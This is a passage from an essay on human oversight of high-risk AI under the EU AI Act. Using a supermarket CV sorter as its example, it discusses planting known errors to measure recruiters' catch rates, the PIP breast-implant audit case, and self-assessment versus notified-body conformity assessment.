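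This is a problem for Article 14, because a company has most reason to buy a system that outperforms its staff. Explanations of the AI's output, which are meant to help overseers under the Act, made no significant difference on average. However, oversight has purposes besides improving average accuracy. A doctor who makes a diagnostic program slightly less accurate overall may still be worth having if she catches the one error in a thousand that would kill a patient. Few laboratory experiments are large enough to detect such a benefit.

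The experiments may also underrate people because participants had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical participant judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice. When people got explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations. When people got both explanations and feedback, the combination did better by 0.30, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. No study in the sample directly compared people with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies might explain the result.

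If feedback does help, recruiters are badly placed to benefit, because they never learn which rejected applicants would have done well.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that weak oversight can be worse than none. He reviewed 41 policies and found three approaches: restricting decisions made solely by an algorithm, preserving officials' discretion to depart from its advice, and requiring "meaningful" human involvement. If people can't do what these policies require, he says, the policies shield governments from scrutiny without addressing the harm the algorithms do. For example, a welfare office could defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the clerk who approves its decisions.

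Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, with public review before they adopt it. The later research supports his doubts, but the bird experiment shows that it would be too harsh to dismiss human oversight in general. A supermarket can't put its hiring software to a public vote, but it could reasonably be required to show that its recruiters catch errors.

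### Planting errors in the queue

An employer can measure oversight by hiding known errors among real cases. Airports already do this with baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags and recording who notices. The supermarket could write a fictional CV that clearly suits the job, show it to a recruiter with a false low ranking, and see whether she overrules it. It should also include fictional CVs with correct rankings to count how often she wrongly overrules the sorter.

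Suppose the sorter gives the wrong recommendation for 5 per cent of applicants. Before release, the provider runs the test on volunteers who check thirty CVs an hour. The supermarket then repeats the test with recruiters who check four hundred in a morning. Each morning, the supermarket adds four planted errors and twenty correct cases to the queue, so after fifty mornings it has 200 planted errors and 1,000 correct cases.

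If *e* is the sorter's error rate, *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch and *w* the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly overrule, then

remaining error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

| | No reviewer | Volunteers | Supermarket recruiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | – | 170 of 200 (85%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |
| Correct cases wrongly overruled | – | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
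| Remaining error rate | 5% | 2.65% | 4.2% |
| Wrong outcomes among 40,000 applicants | 2,000 | 1,060 | 1,680 |

For the supermarket, the calculation is 0.05 × 0.65 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.042. With 200 planted errors, the 95 per cent interval for its catch rate is about 28 to 42 per cent, well below the volunteers' 85 per cent. Both groups used the same software, with the same override button and declaration of conformity.

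Now suppose the provider improves the sorter until only 1 per cent of its recommendations are wrong, while the recruiters' rates stay the same. The remaining error rate is 0.01 × 0.65 + 0.99 × 0.01, or 1.64 per cent. The supermarket would make about 656 mistakes with its recruiters and 400 without them, because the recruiters now have so many more correct recommendations to overrule by accident.

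That total gives every mistake equal weight, although some are worse than others. Inviting an unsuitable applicant wastes half an hour, while rejecting a suitable one because she is a woman is unlawful. The supermarket should therefore count the two kinds of mistake separately, and might sensibly accept a few extra interviews to prevent unlawful rejections.

Like other behavioural tests, this one reveals only the kinds of error that somebody thought to include. If the sorter moves every woman down fifteen places, each CV's position may still look reasonable, so the supermarket would also need to compare the results for women and men.

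The planted cases shouldn't be so common that recruiters start looking for them, and no real applicant should lose a place to a fictional one. But the test takes fairly little work. It adds 1,200 CVs to the queue, which is about three mornings' work for one recruiter, plus the time to write them. If the supermarket tells recruiters afterwards which errors they missed, they also get feedback that their normal work doesn't provide.

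### The breast implants nobody tested

An assessor would have to look beyond the provider's documents to find out about the recruiters. EU law has sometimes required little of this, as a scandal over breast implants shows. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. According to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017), some 300,000 women received these implants.

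PIP had appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to audit its quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests on the implants.

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after French authorities discovered in 2010 that PIP was using unapproved silicone (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, 2017). PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that an inspection of PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed that it wasn't using the approved gel.

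The Court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if it had evidence that a device might not comply (Irish Legal News, *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*). The Court also confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect the people who end up with the product (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). It left national courts to decide whether those people could claim damages. Schmitt lost in Germany, but in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other women.

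Two months after the Schmitt judgment, the EU adopted new rules requiring notified bodies to visit makers of many medical devices unannounced at least once every five years. Such a visit might have caught PIP, because the wrong silicone was on its premises. But an unannounced visit to the sorter's provider would reveal little about oversight, because the recruiters work elsewhere.

The court was interpreting an older law on medical devices, so its judgment doesn't settle what notified bodies must do under the AI Act. Even if they had a duty to act on evidence, that duty would help only if somebody collected the evidence. A catch rate of 35 per cent would give an assessor good reason to ask questions, but the supermarket won't have that figure unless it plants errors.

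### Self-assessment or an outside assessor?

The sorter's provider assesses its own compliance under internal control, while some biometric providers need a notified body to assess theirs. Self-assessment is cheaper, and a provider that knows its system well can repeat the checks for every version, but the provider also has an interest in passing. A notified body is more independent, but the provider chooses and pays it, as PIP did with TÜV Rheinland.

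Another difference, according to Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, is that internal control requires only a one-time check of the provider's quality management, whereas a notified body has to keep auditing it. They argue that a single inspection of a system with unpredictable behaviour is inconclusive, so somebody must also examine the organisation behind it and watch the system in operation. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which approves conformity assessors, so their employer has some interest in outside assessment. Their argument is still good, and it applies even more to oversight, since a supermarket can suddenly double its recruiters' workload without changing the software.

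Jacobs and colleagues also feared that a draft of the 2026 amendments would let some AI systems in regulated products pass conformity assessment with only an audit of the organisation. The European Union avoided this in the final version. It keeps the checks on the system's documentation and adds continuing audits of quality management, though neither applies to the sorter.

Requiring a notified body to assess every high-risk system would be expensive and probably impractical for now, because there are too few such bodies. Assessors used to examining products may also lack the expertise to test oversight properly. Langer and colleagues worry about small companies in particular, which often can't afford a compliance department, let alone a series of experiments.

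Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use a mathematical model to explain why a company might do the visible part of compliance and little else. Buyers demand a minimum level of auditability, so the vendor supplies exactly that. If switching to another vendor would be expensive, a buyer can't do much with the problems it finds, so it monitors less. The regulator then gets less evidence, the vendor faces a smaller expected penalty, and it spends less on preventing harm. Up to the point where it has prevented all harm, the vendor's effort is

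effort = (penalty ÷ cost of prevention) × (*H* + *Δ*)

*H* is the vendor's exposure through its own auditability and the buyer's monitoring, and *Δ* is its exposure through independent audits. In the worked example, the penalty and the cost cancel out, and the chance of harm is 0.60 minus the vendor's effort. When switching is expensive and there are no independent audits, *H* is 0.23 and the chance of harm is 37 per cent. Cheaper switching raises *H* to 0.33 and lowers the chance of harm to 27 per cent. Adding independent audits with a *Δ* of 1 lowers it to zero.

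Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they don't predict how much audits would achieve in practice. Their independent audits also produce evidence that the vendor can't suppress, which a notified body can't offer if it mostly sees what the provider shows it. But the mechanism fits oversight well, because an override button and a training video are cheap and easy to show a buyer, while a limit on each recruiter's workload is expensive and hard for outsiders to see.

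Some outside assessors do talk to the people who use a system. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a review of how an organisation built and uses a system and of the results it gets. The assessor interviews everyone from managers to users and affected people, compares their answers with a table of good practice, and writes a report that recommends improvements. An assessor who interviewed a recruiter at the supermarket would probably learn about the four hundred rankings.

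Kim and colleagues tried the method on a tool that labels business documents at a large company and another that helps a public agency allocate housing. They also interviewed six experts. They found early signs that the method is usable and identifies problems specific to each system, but they applied it themselves and acknowledge that it needs much more testing. A voluntary review also happens only if the company wants one.

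The provider could fix part of the problem through its instructions for use, which deployers have to follow. It could build in a tool for planting errors, tell deployers to use it every quarter, and limit each recruiter to, for example, a hundred rankings each morning. A provider that did this alone would make its sorter look more expensive to run than a competitor's. A harmonised standard could apply the same measures to every provider, and an assessor could check before release that the tool works. The supermarket would still have to supply the catch rates, and an authority would have to request them.
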